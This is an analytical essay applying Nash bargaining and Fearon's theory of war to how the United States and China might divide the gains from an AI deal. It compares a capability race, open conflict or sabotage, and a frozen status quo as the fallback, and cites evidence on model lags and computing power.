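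This kind of analysis builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how much caution competing teams give up, depending on their capability, their hostility to each other and what they know about one another. According to Abraham and colleagues, that model leaves out the incentives behind each side's decision to invest in the race, which their own model adds.

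### An equal race gives an equal split

The RAND model treats the two countries as identical, so neither has an advantage in a bargain. They get equal payoffs if both race, and also if both hold back. Nash's formula then divides the 100 units equally, whatever the values of A, B, x and c. The cost c falls equally on both countries, so it changes only the size of the surplus.

A leader that wants more than half therefore has to argue that the race is unequal. It might have better odds when both states race at the same pace, gain more from winning, or suffer less from the dangers. If the leader wins 70 per cent of the time and each state loses 5 from racing, the disagreement values are 40 for the leader and 20 for the follower, and the split is 60/40. If the follower loses 15 instead of 5, its disagreement value falls to 10 and the split becomes 65/35.

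Unequal odds can also give the two states different reasons to race. Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning if both go at the same pace, 85 per cent if only it accelerates and 50 per cent if only the follower does. Winning is worth 50 more than losing, and c is 8. The leader would gain 7.5 by accelerating alone, which is less than c, so it would rather hold back as long as the follower does. The follower would gain 10 by accelerating alone, so it races. The leader then races too, because otherwise its chance of winning would fall by 20 percentage points. Since the leader races only because the follower does, the follower's offer of restraint is worth something to it.

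### Racing while the talks go on

All of this assumes that the two states keep doing the same thing for as long as they disagree, but they could race after one failed meeting and hold back after the next. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies this kind of bargaining by adding a game to Rubinstein's model of offers and counter-offers. The two sides play the game after each refusal, and it determines what they earn until the next offer.

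One of their examples has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. In the terms used here, a deal is worth 100 units per period. Until the states reach one, each gets 40 per period if both hold back and nothing if both race. If only one races, it gets 60 and the other loses 20. In one equilibrium, both states race after every refusal, so they earn nothing without a deal. If they are patient, they therefore agree at once on a split very close to 50/50.

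But the same game has another equilibrium that favours the follower. Whenever the follower refuses an offer, it races and the leader holds back. The leader accepts losing 20 because the follower's next offer makes up for it. The follower keeps to this arrangement because otherwise both states would switch to the first equilibrium, where the follower would get only half. Because refusing is now so attractive to the follower, the leader has to offer it about 70 units to settle. An opposite arrangement would give the leader about 70. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine the split, even though both states know all of them and are fully rational.

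When there are several such equilibria, some involve delay. A state may hold out through several rounds of costly racing because, if it made a better offer early, the other side would expect to move to the equilibrium worst for the state that made the offer. Rubinstein's original model has no such delays. Busch and Wen found that how long the delay can last depends on the payoffs during disagreement, not on how impatient the parties are.

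In another of their examples, a state that races alone gets 90, the other loses 110, and the rest is unchanged. A state would now gain less from racing alone than it would have to pay the other to hold back, so that arrangement fails. Mutual restraint fails too, because each state would gain 50 by breaking it and restraint is worth only 40. The two states therefore race after every refusal, and the only equilibrium is an immediate, roughly equal settlement.

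The same reasoning applies to the RAND numbers if the states receive those payoffs in every period. Let the left-hand side of the RAND test be 10, as before. If c is 3, each state gets 3 more when both hold back than when both race, but it could gain another 7 by racing while the other holds back. Neither gains enough from mutual restraint to compensate the other for holding back, so they can only race while they disagree. If c is 8, mutual restraint is worth 8 more to each state than racing together, and racing alone adds only 2. Restraint during the talks then becomes possible if the states are patient enough, even though racing is still the dominant choice in any single period. The threshold for c is 5, half the left-hand side of the test.

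A race is a firm disagreement point only when the losses it causes both governments are small compared with the advantage of getting ahead. Otherwise the split of the gains depends partly on how each government expects the other to behave between meetings, and the formula gives only one of several possible answers.

### How far ahead the United States is

Calculating the leader's share requires a value for p. The usual evidence for p is the lag between American and Chinese models, which analysts measure in several ways.

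*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The highest score was 368. The scores are an imperfect comparison of the two countries, because China may have better closed models and, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

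On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, every leading model from 2023 to late 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's testing centre for AI, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of CAISI's nine tests used questions that developers could not have seen, which may help explain why it found a longer lag than Raschka did.

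Some reports give the gap in scores instead, which makes it sound much smaller. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. These reports do not necessarily contradict the others, since a difference of a few per cent in score can take months to make up.

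Hacking ability matters more to a military rival than average performance does, and here the lag seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, and its earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to 10 months. Even a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a cyberattack evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI cautioned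 that its estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than for other models because it rested on a single set of 41 tasks.

The difference in computing power is far larger. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The ratio is about seven to one, although Chinese firms can rent chips abroad.

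China's own chip production will not close this gap soon. Epoch AI estimated that the American company Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Every advanced AI chip needs this memory. Epoch AI projected that the ratio would fall to 11 by 2028, but that Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory would grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period.

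The American lead depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. A state's fallback in a race therefore includes the export rules that would apply without a deal.

Converting these figures into a chance of winning also requires knowing how far off the finish is and how unpredictable progress will be. Suppose today's lag is the best guess of how much later the follower would finish, and the true difference varies around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. A three-month lag would then give the leader a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a seven-month lag would give it 72 per cent. With the earlier payoffs, the splits would be 55/45 and 61/39. If the finish is so distant that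 the standard deviation is three years, a seven-month lag gives the leader only a 58 per cent chance, and the split is 54/46. The standard deviations are invented, but the calculation shows why the choice between a three-month and a seven-month estimate matters less when the race is long.

### Whether a lead of months lasts

The payoffs of 60 and 10 assume that the winner gains something the loser cannot soon get for itself. There is good reason to doubt this, because Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after the first closed model to reach the same score. If a follower can match the leader's technology within a few months, the leader may gain little by winning.

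The follower may even be better off in some ways, because it can learn from the leader's work without making all of the same mistakes. Abraham and colleagues call such a second-mover advantage plausible and significant, and acknowledge that it would change their results. They also cite evidence that China may be focusing on the wide use of AI and the United States on building the most advanced models, in which case the two countries are not quite competing for the same thing.

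The leader's share falls sharply if the winner's advantage is temporary. In the starting case, winning is worth 50 units more than losing, which at a discount rate of 5 per cent equals an extra 2.5 units a year forever. If the winner earns that extra amount for only three months, it is worth about 0.6 units. The leader's share then falls from 60 to 50.1, even though its chance of winning is still 70 per cent.

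The main reply is that a few months could matter much more once AI does a large part of AI research. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 argues that the gap matters because AI is improving exponentially. The length of the software tasks that models can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a state with an eight-month lead has models that can handle tasks four times as long. If AI-driven research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 256 times as long. With an advantage of that size, the leader might be able to do something decisive before the follower caught up.

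Faster progress lengthens the lag in months only if the leader also has some advantage besides better AI. If each state's progress depended only on how good its AI already was, the follower would go through the same stages at the same speed, always eight months later. The most obvious additional advantage is computing power, because a state with seven times as many chips can run many more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Secrecy could have a similar effect if laboratories kept their best models for their own research.

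So far there is little sign that the lag is growing. Moonshot's models were 95 days behind when Kimi K3 was released and 64 days behind when its successor was, and AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking also fell. In November 2026 an American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the earlier trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues said that AI's contributions to research could accelerate progress, but described the score as "just one data point". All of these figures come from models that outsiders can test, so they would not show a lead that existed only inside a laboratory.

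The leader has a better argument that does not depend on being first. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, though by Epoch AI's measure they did not. But it argued that the American advantage in chips would matter more than model quality, because computing power also determines how widely a country can use AI. Suppose that winning the race brings nothing and that two equally equipped states would each get 35. If the leader's extra chips let it earn 45 while the follower earns 25, the split is 60/40 again. For the United States, this is a stronger argument than a lead of a few months, at least until China can make or buy enough chips.

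## Open conflict as the no-deal outcome

The values for a capability race did not include the chance that one state attacks the other. A state that is falling behind might attack while it still can, or the leader might attack to keep its lead. If the no-deal outcome is war, the split of the gains depends on who would win and how much each side would lose. A lead in AI may not do much to help a state win or limit its losses.

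### War as a costly lottery

War destroys things, so two states that fight and then settle would both have done better with the same settlement and no fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard treatment, asks why they don't agree on that settlement beforehand.

Fearon treats war as a lottery with an expensive ticket. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. State A wins with probability p, and the winner takes it all. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. On average, war gives them

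d_A = p − c_A

d_B = 1 − p − c_B

A settlement that gives x to A and 1 − x to B is better than war for A if x is more than p − c_A. It is better for B if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, meaning x is less than p + c_B. Every division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B therefore beats war for both. This range has width c_A + c_B, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting costs something.

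In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split between 30/70 and 70/30 is better for both. This holds only if the prize can be divided and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

Fearon does not work out which division in the range the two sides would choose. Nash's formula does, if war is the disagreement point:

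x = (1 + d_A − d_B)/2 = (1 + p − c_A − 1 + p + c_B)/2 = p + (c_B − c_A)/2

This is the midpoint of the range. Each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning, plus half the difference in costs if fighting would cost it less than the other side, or minus half the difference if fighting would cost it more. The two people with $100 would split it equally, but if fighting cost one of them $40 instead of $20, that person would get only $40.

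### Why the leader may do worse

In the running example a deal is worth 100 units, but the winner of a war would get less than that, because some of the gains come from cooperation. Call the prize V and the costs C_A and C_B, all in units. The same steps give

leader's share = 50 + (p − 0.5)V + (C_B − C_A)/2

Suppose a deal would give two states 100 to divide. If they fight instead, the prize is 60, each has an even chance of winning it, and each loses 40 in the fighting whether or not it wins. War is then worth 30 − 40 = −10 to each state, so the deal creates a surplus of 120 over war. Dividing that surplus equally gives each state 50. If the leader would lose 60 in the fighting rather than 40, its disagreement value falls to −30 and the surplus rises to 140. Each state then gains 70 over war, which leaves the leader with 40 and the follower with 60.

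| Change to the war | d_A | d_B | Surplus | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case (p = 0.5, V = 60, both pay 40) | −10 | −10 | 120 | 50/50 |
| Both pay 100 | −70 | −70 | 240 | 50/50 |
| Leader pays 60 | −30 | −10 | 140 | 40/60 |
| Leader wins 70 per cent of the time | 2 | −22 | 120 | 62/38 |
| Leader wins 70 per cent of the time but pays 60 | −18 | −22 | 140 | 52/48 |
| The same, with a prize of 20 | −46 | −34 | 180 | 44/56 |

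The formula does not include a lead in AI. A lead helps only if it improves the leader's chance of winning or reduces the damage the leader would suffer, and it could easily increase that damage. The leader probably has more data centres, more valuable AI companies and an economy that relies more on both. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In the example, a leader that would lose 20 units more than the follower needs a 67 per cent chance of winning to get back to an equal split.

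The last two rows of the table differ only in the size of the prize. Fearon points out that he measures the losses from war relative to what the winner gains, so a war over very little counts as having large losses even if it does little damage. A state with a military edge does better when the stakes are high, because it has more to win. When the stakes are low, the split depends on the difference between the damage each state would suffer.

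### An objection to sharing the savings equally

A deal saves what a war would destroy, and Nash's formula divides that saving equally. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, object that this pushes the split towards 50/50 as conflict becomes more destructive, however unequal the two sides are. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. A lawsuit would waste seven, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Nash's formula gives them 5.5 and 4.5, although the first sibling would get twice as much as the other in court.

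Their alternative relies on the fact that a conflict's outcome depends on what is at stake. Neither sibling would accept less than a lawsuit would bring, so they can settle three of the euros, with two going to the stronger sibling and one to the weaker, and argue only about the remaining seven. A lawsuit over seven euros would be smaller. If it would waste four and again leave two and one, they can settle those three as well, and so on until nothing is left to dispute. The stronger sibling ends up with 6.67 euros and the weaker with 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in the lawsuit.

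If a conflict over the 100 units would destroy 80 and leave the leader with 15 and the follower with 5, Nash's formula gives a 55/45 split and this method gives 75/25. If it would destroy only 20 and leave them with 60 and 20, Nash's formula gives 70/30, but this method still gives 75/25.

The choice between the two depends on whether states can settle part of a dispute and keep to that settlement while they fight over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics note that countries at war do accept limits, such as sparing civilian targets, and that India and Pakistan have at times kept their fighting to border skirmishes. This makes their method plausible for a limited conflict, but much less so for a nuclear war. The method also assumes that conflict leaves each side with something. It doesn't work when both sides end up below zero, as in most of the table above, because there is no ratio of winnings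 to copy.

### Why states fight when a deal would be better

If a better deal almost always exists, war needs some explanation before it can serve as the no-deal outcome. Fearon considers three.

Private information is one reason states may fail to reach a deal. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has reasons to bluff or hide what it knows. Suppose two people are fighting over $100, and the fight costs each of them $20. If both are certain they will win, each expects to come away with $80, and no split can satisfy both. Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed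 its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

AI could make states more likely to misjudge how a war would go. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might go to war thinking they had good chances.

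The second explanation, which requires no mistake by anyone, is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. Suppose the 100 units arrive as 5 units a year forever, which is worth 100 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. A war would cost each side 20 units. The follower would have an even chance of winning everything if it fought today, but the leader's progress in AI will cut that chance to 10 per cent within a year.

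Fighting now is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, so both would prefer any lasting split between 30/70 and 70/30. But a year from now, war will be worth only 10 − 20 = −10 to the follower, so the leader could take everything and the follower wouldn't fight. Since the leader can't commit to holding back then, the most it can reliably offer is all 5 units of the first year. That is less than the 30 the follower expects from fighting now, so the follower attacks. It would hold back only if the war cost it more than 45.

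The example follows Fearon in assuming that the stronger side later takes all it can get. Peace would still fail under a milder assumption. If the two states renegotiated by Nash's formula after a year, with war as the disagreement point, the follower would get 10 units from then on. Even if the follower also received all of the first year's income, that would be worth less than 15 today.

Fearon stresses that a declining state may fight even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rising state may therefore gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let a rival take compensating territory. For the leader in AI, this might mean letting the follower own advanced chips instead of renting access to them. Payments would not have the same effect unless the follower could be sure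 they would continue.

Such a transfer has its own danger, because the recipient can use its new strength to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and this led to a war both sides wanted to avoid. A leading state that gave the follower enough chips to reassure it might have to negotiate again a few years later with a stronger opponent.

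An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. If surprise raised either side's chance of victory from 50 to 75 per cent, each could expect 75 − 20 = 55 units from attacking first, and 100 units cannot be divided so that both sides get that much. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often starts a war by itself, but it narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep.

The third explanation is that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon finds this the weakest of the three, because states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, which seems right for AI. Only one state can be first to build a decisive system, but it could make a deal to share what the system produces if the other state had reason to believe its promises.

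### Which wars count in the bargain

A deliberate war is a walk-out, and it is almost never worth more to the attacker than the bargain. If the race is the deadlock, the bargain gives the leader 60 and the follower 40. Even if the leader were certain to win a war without losses, it would get only the prize of 60, which it can get by signing. The follower would need better than a two-thirds chance of winning, also without losses, to expect more than its 40. Both sides know this, so neither can get better terms by threatening to start a war.

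Preventive war is the exception. The option to fight does limit the deal when the follower expects the leader to break its promise of 40 units, because attacking is then worth more to the follower than the agreement.

Wars caused by private information are closer to breakdowns, although some government has to order them. Neither side wants war when the talks begin, and neither knows how far it can push before the other fights. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, it is best to treat such a war as a yearly risk.

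Suppose the states still earn 2.25 and 1.25 units a year while talks continue, and a war would leave the leader at −30 and the follower at −10, because the leader has more to lose. The formula for deadlock with a risk of breakdown then gives the following splits.

| Yearly risk of war | Leader's disagreement value | Follower's disagreement value | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 25 | 60/40 |
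| 5 per cent | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50/50 |
| 20 per cent | −15 | −3 | 44/56 |
| War is certain and immediate | −30 | −10 | 40/60 |

The earlier example of accidental war had the opposite result, a 75/25 split, because there the follower had more to lose. When war is the no-deal outcome, bargaining favours the state that would suffer less from it, and this advantage grows with the risk of war.

When states have nuclear weapons, it is especially important to treat the risk of war, rather than war itself, as the no-deal outcome. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not give a state a reliable way to destroy another's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and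 other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the leader cannot safely invade the follower however far ahead it gets, and a full-scale war would leave both with losses many times larger than the gains they are bargaining over.

Nash's formula gives an absurd answer if a war like that is treated as the certain result of no deal. If the leader would lose 1,200 units and the follower 1,000, with the same even chance at the prize of 60, the leader's share is −50, so it would have to hand over all 100 units plus another 50. If the risk of war is one in a thousand each year, the same war changes the split only from 60/40 to about 58/42. Even this small shift depends on a difference in damage between the two sides that nobody could estimate with any confidence.

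### Sabotage short of war

A state could stop a rival's AI project without starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might dominate all the others permanently, so its rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to achieving it, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by force. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying to build it.

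Sabotage is part of a deadlock, because two governments can damage each other's projects and go on talking. It affects the bargain by changing what the race is worth. In the starting case for the race, if sabotage by the follower would cut the leader's chance of winning from 70 to 55 per cent, the disagreement values become 37.5 and 32.5 and the split moves from 60/40 to 52.5/47.5. The follower gets 7.5 more units without sabotaging anything, as long as the leader believes it would carry out the sabotage.

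Whether the leader should believe the follower's threat of sabotage depends on the risk of escalation. Suppose sabotage might start a war worth −10 to the follower. The follower would still do better by going ahead if the chance of war were below about 18 per cent. At that chance, sabotage leaves it with an average of 25 units, the same as an undisturbed race. But if the war were worth −1,000 to the follower, a 0.7 per cent chance of war would be enough to deter it.

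This is one of the main objections in Wildeford and Delaney (2025), *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that preference by committing to massive retaliation.

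Wildeford and Delaney's other objections come from comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and other states can see it coming and know who launched it. Progress in AI is gradual, so the United States could approach superintelligence in steps each too small to justify an attack. It could also hide some of the work, and a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Sabotage might also fail, since a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. They also doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance, because China was only months behind and could steal technology it could not build.

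Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself and a lead of a few months could become decisive. A defender of the theory, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposed the recursion as the missing red line. Thousands of AI systems doing research without people would probably need months to produce a decisive result, and rivals could notice and disrupt the work in that time.

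The reply is persuasive about why a small lead might matter, but less persuasive about the red line. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, though people still directed much of it. The change to fully autonomous research may not happen on any obvious day, and a government would have to decide whether to risk a war over a difference of degree.

Delaney later estimated the probabilities behind this disagreement in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025). He gave a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply about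 a 25 per cent chance that deterrence of this kind slows AI development. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down, which is where the danger of a wider war is greatest. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt that deterrence will slow AI development.

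### Who would attack first

So far this section has treated the follower as the attacker, but the leader might have a stronger motive. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three ways the race for AGI could lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, and found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one.

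This fits Fearon's account of commitment. A state that has AGI alone is at the height of its power and will decline once a rival catches up, so it has the most to fear from waiting. A lead of only a few months is worth little in a race, but its shortness might tempt the leader to use force before the lead disappears. The follower would then have to consider what the leader might do with its advantage, even if the follower expected to catch up soon.

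Karl Mueller of RAND argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that what governments believe may matter more than what AI can do. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack a rival it feared was about to build one that could. Mueller describes three ways to prevent this. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer transparency and shared technology so that the rival has less reason to attack. The third is itself a bargain over the gains from AI, and the other two change the terms on which states bargain.

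Newer proposals rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry able to withstand attacks, partly so that conflict does not interrupt its progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, is more pessimistic, arguing that if the first state to reach AGI wins everything, states will rush to deploy unsafe systems before their rivals do, and deterrence will not stop them.

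Resilience would also change the split. If better protection meant sabotage could cut the leader's chance of winning from 70 per cent to only 65, instead of 55, the split would be 57.5/42.5 instead of 52.5/47.5. MAIM's supporters want both states to keep their AI projects vulnerable so that each can stop the other from racing ahead. In this example, agreeing to stay vulnerable would reduce the leader's share by 5 units, so it might reasonably ask for something in return.

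## A frozen status quo as the no-deal outcome

Unlike a race or a war, a frozen status quo would leave each state with the AI it has today. Someone might measure the gains from a deal against the present because they expect AI development to stop if the talks fail, or because they think today's holdings are the fair baseline whatever would happen without a deal. Either view could be right even if the other is wrong.

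Suppose the leader earns 1 unit a year from its present AI and the follower earns 0.75. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent freeze is worth 1/0.05 = 20 to the leader and 0.75/0.05 = 15 to the follower. A deal worth 100 in total therefore creates a surplus of 65. Splitting the surplus equally gives each side 32.5, so the leader ends up with 52.5 and the follower with 47.5. The leader got 60 when the fallback was a capability race worth 45 to it and 25 to the follower. It gets less when the fallback is a freeze because most of its advantage lies in the AI it expects to build, which a freeze would prevent.

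### Whether development would stop

Louk and Gamage (2015) note in *Preventing Government Shutdowns* that in nearly every area of law, the status quo stays in effect if lawmakers cannot pass something new. The United States budget is an exception, because the government shuts down if lawmakers don't pass a new one by the end of the year.

When lawmakers can't agree on a budget, whether a programme keeps its funding depends on a rule they adopted earlier. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, distinguish mandatory spending, which continues by law until lawmakers change it, from discretionary spending, which lapses without a new agreement. Suppose two parties disagree about a programme that cost $10 billion last year. If the spending is mandatory, the party that likes the programme can keep the $10 billion by refusing any change. If it is discretionary,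 the programme gets nothing unless the other party consents each year. Azzimonti, Mihalache and Karpuska (2020), in *Bargaining over Mandatory Spending and Entitlements*, analyse a mandatory rule under which last year's spending bill applies again unless a majority changes it.

States building AI have no such rule, and nobody has the authority to order laboratories in both countries to stop.

The comparison with legislatures is also misleading because a failed bill leaves the law unchanged but doesn't stop the activity the law governs. If a parliament rejects a lower speed limit, people keep driving. The present rules in the United States and China let companies train ever more capable models, and companies in both countries released stronger ones while their governments were talking in 2026. Leaving those rules unchanged would produce a capability race.

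The payoffs also suggest that states are unlikely to halt spontaneously. A freeze gives each state the same payoff as mutual restraint in the earlier example of threats, where both preferred a safe race to restraint. If the race carries a 5 per cent yearly risk of disaster, both would prefer a freeze to a race, but each would do better still by racing while the other held back. Close monitoring could remove that temptation, and under some conditions fear of a catastrophe might make both governments pause without a treaty.

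Rival powers have paused without a treaty before. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Each side could detect most of the other's tests from a distance, but AI training is much harder to detect this way.

The two states would also have to agree on what to stop. If they stopped training new models but kept installing chips, the state with more chips could keep widening its lead in AI use. If they also froze chip numbers, a more efficient way of running existing models could still change the balance. A mutual halt therefore usually needs its own agreement, and the no-deal outcome for that agreement is probably a continued race.

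A freeze might not last either. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance each year of collapsing into a race worth 45 and 25. The formula for deadlock with a yearly risk then gives

d_A = (1 + 0.05 × 45)/0.10 = 32.5

d_B = (0.75 + 0.05 × 25)/0.10 = 20

and the split is about 56/44. At a yearly risk of 20 per cent the values are 40 and 23, and the leader gets 58.5. A freeze that both sides expect to end soon has almost the same effect on the split as the race itself.

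Once in place, a freeze would also become the fallback for the next round of talks, as a mandatory spending programme does. If the race is safe, agreeing to a permanent freeze before dividing the gains would reduce the leader's share by 7.5 units, so the leader might demand compensation before stopping. If the race carries the 5 per cent risk of disaster, the split without a freeze is 55/45. Agreeing to the freeze first would then reduce the leader's share by only 2.5 units, and neither state would face that risk during the talks.

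### Starting from where the two states are

A government could admit that a freeze is unlikely and still argue that present holdings are the right starting point. Fairness matters somewhat in practice, because nobody can enforce a deal between great powers and a state that thinks the terms unjust has less reason to keep them. Governments have argued about starting points before, including over who should profit from minerals on the deep seabed. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what rules people would agree to live under, because such theories need what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "no agreement position".

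The economist James Buchanan took existing rights as the starting point for any change simply because they exist, and he explained in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, that saying so does not defend them. He also did not think that present holdings determine what people can bargain for. His line "We start from here, from where we are" (Buchanan 1975) still makes him an obvious person to cite for someone who wants to start from the present.

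In an earlier chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan imagines two people on an island without law. Each can produce food, guard it or steal the other's. Eventually, neither can gain by changing how they divide their own effort among these activities. Buchanan calls what each person has at that point the "natural distribution". He does not assume that it is equal, since one of them may be better at stealing or guarding. Both can gain from a disarmament contract that limits the effort they waste on attack and defence.

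In his example, the struggle leaves A with 10 units and B with 2. They then disarm and each gains 5, so A has 15 and B has 7. Nash's formula gives the same division of 22 units when the fallbacks are 10 and 2. Years later, A comes to believe that a new struggle would leave them with about 6 units each. B now has much less to lose by breaking the agreement, so A may accept 13 units and give B 9 to make the agreement more secure. With the new fallbacks, Nash's formula would give them 11 each, so A would have moved halfway from 15 to 11.

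In a bargain over AI, the natural distribution is what each state would get from a race or a conflict. The leader's head start and export controls count in full, because it would keep both without a deal. The follower's ability to steal model weights also counts. Present holdings matter only as long as they are close to what a struggle would produce. If the follower caught up and the race became worth 35 to each side, a 60/40 deal would be as insecure as A's 15 units, and a leader that reasoned like A might offer 55/45. Two great powers fit Buchanan's observation that when there are only two parties, the threat that either could plunge both back into anarchy enforces their agreement.

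This is a better account of which agreements last than of which are fair. Buchanan applied the reasoning to a case where some people are so much stronger than others that the weak agree to work for them in return for a little more than bare subsistence. He compared this arrangement to a slave contract, and included the case to make his analysis fully general.

His approach also gives little support to freezing the status quo. In the last chapter, *Beyond Pragmatism*, he describes history as producing "an evolving status quo" and says people can make predictions about alternative futures. On that view, the status quo between the two states includes the direction in which AI is heading.

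### Excluding gains made at the other side's expense

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted a starting point that does not reward predation. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he therefore rejected both Buchanan's natural distribution and the game theorist John Harsanyi's choice, the outcome of the two sides' threats, which is the starting point in Nash's model of chosen threats. He replaced them with a condition he called the proviso, after John Locke's demand that people who take something from nature leave "enough, and as good" for others. It forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, compared with what each would have if they had never interacted. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about the book, quotes Gauthier's reason. If you seize the products of my labour and then propose a deal, he wrote, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily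 comply."

The leader keeps most of its head start under this test, because a leader that got ahead through its own research would have the same technology if the follower did not exist. Harming the follower does not by itself breach the proviso. In one of Gauthier's examples, someone dumps waste into a river and kills a neighbour's fish downstream. This does not breach the proviso, because the polluter would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream. Similarly, a leader whose AI ruined some of the follower's industries could keep whatever it would have earned if the follower did not exist.

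Export controls are harder to judge. If the leader only refuses to sell its own chips, the follower is no worse off than if the leader did not exist. If the leader also presses other countries not to sell, the follower may well be worse off. The United States has pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China the machines that print the most advanced chips. Without the United States, China might have bought these machines, but they also might not exist in their present form, because their light source comes from a Californian firm that ASML acquired.

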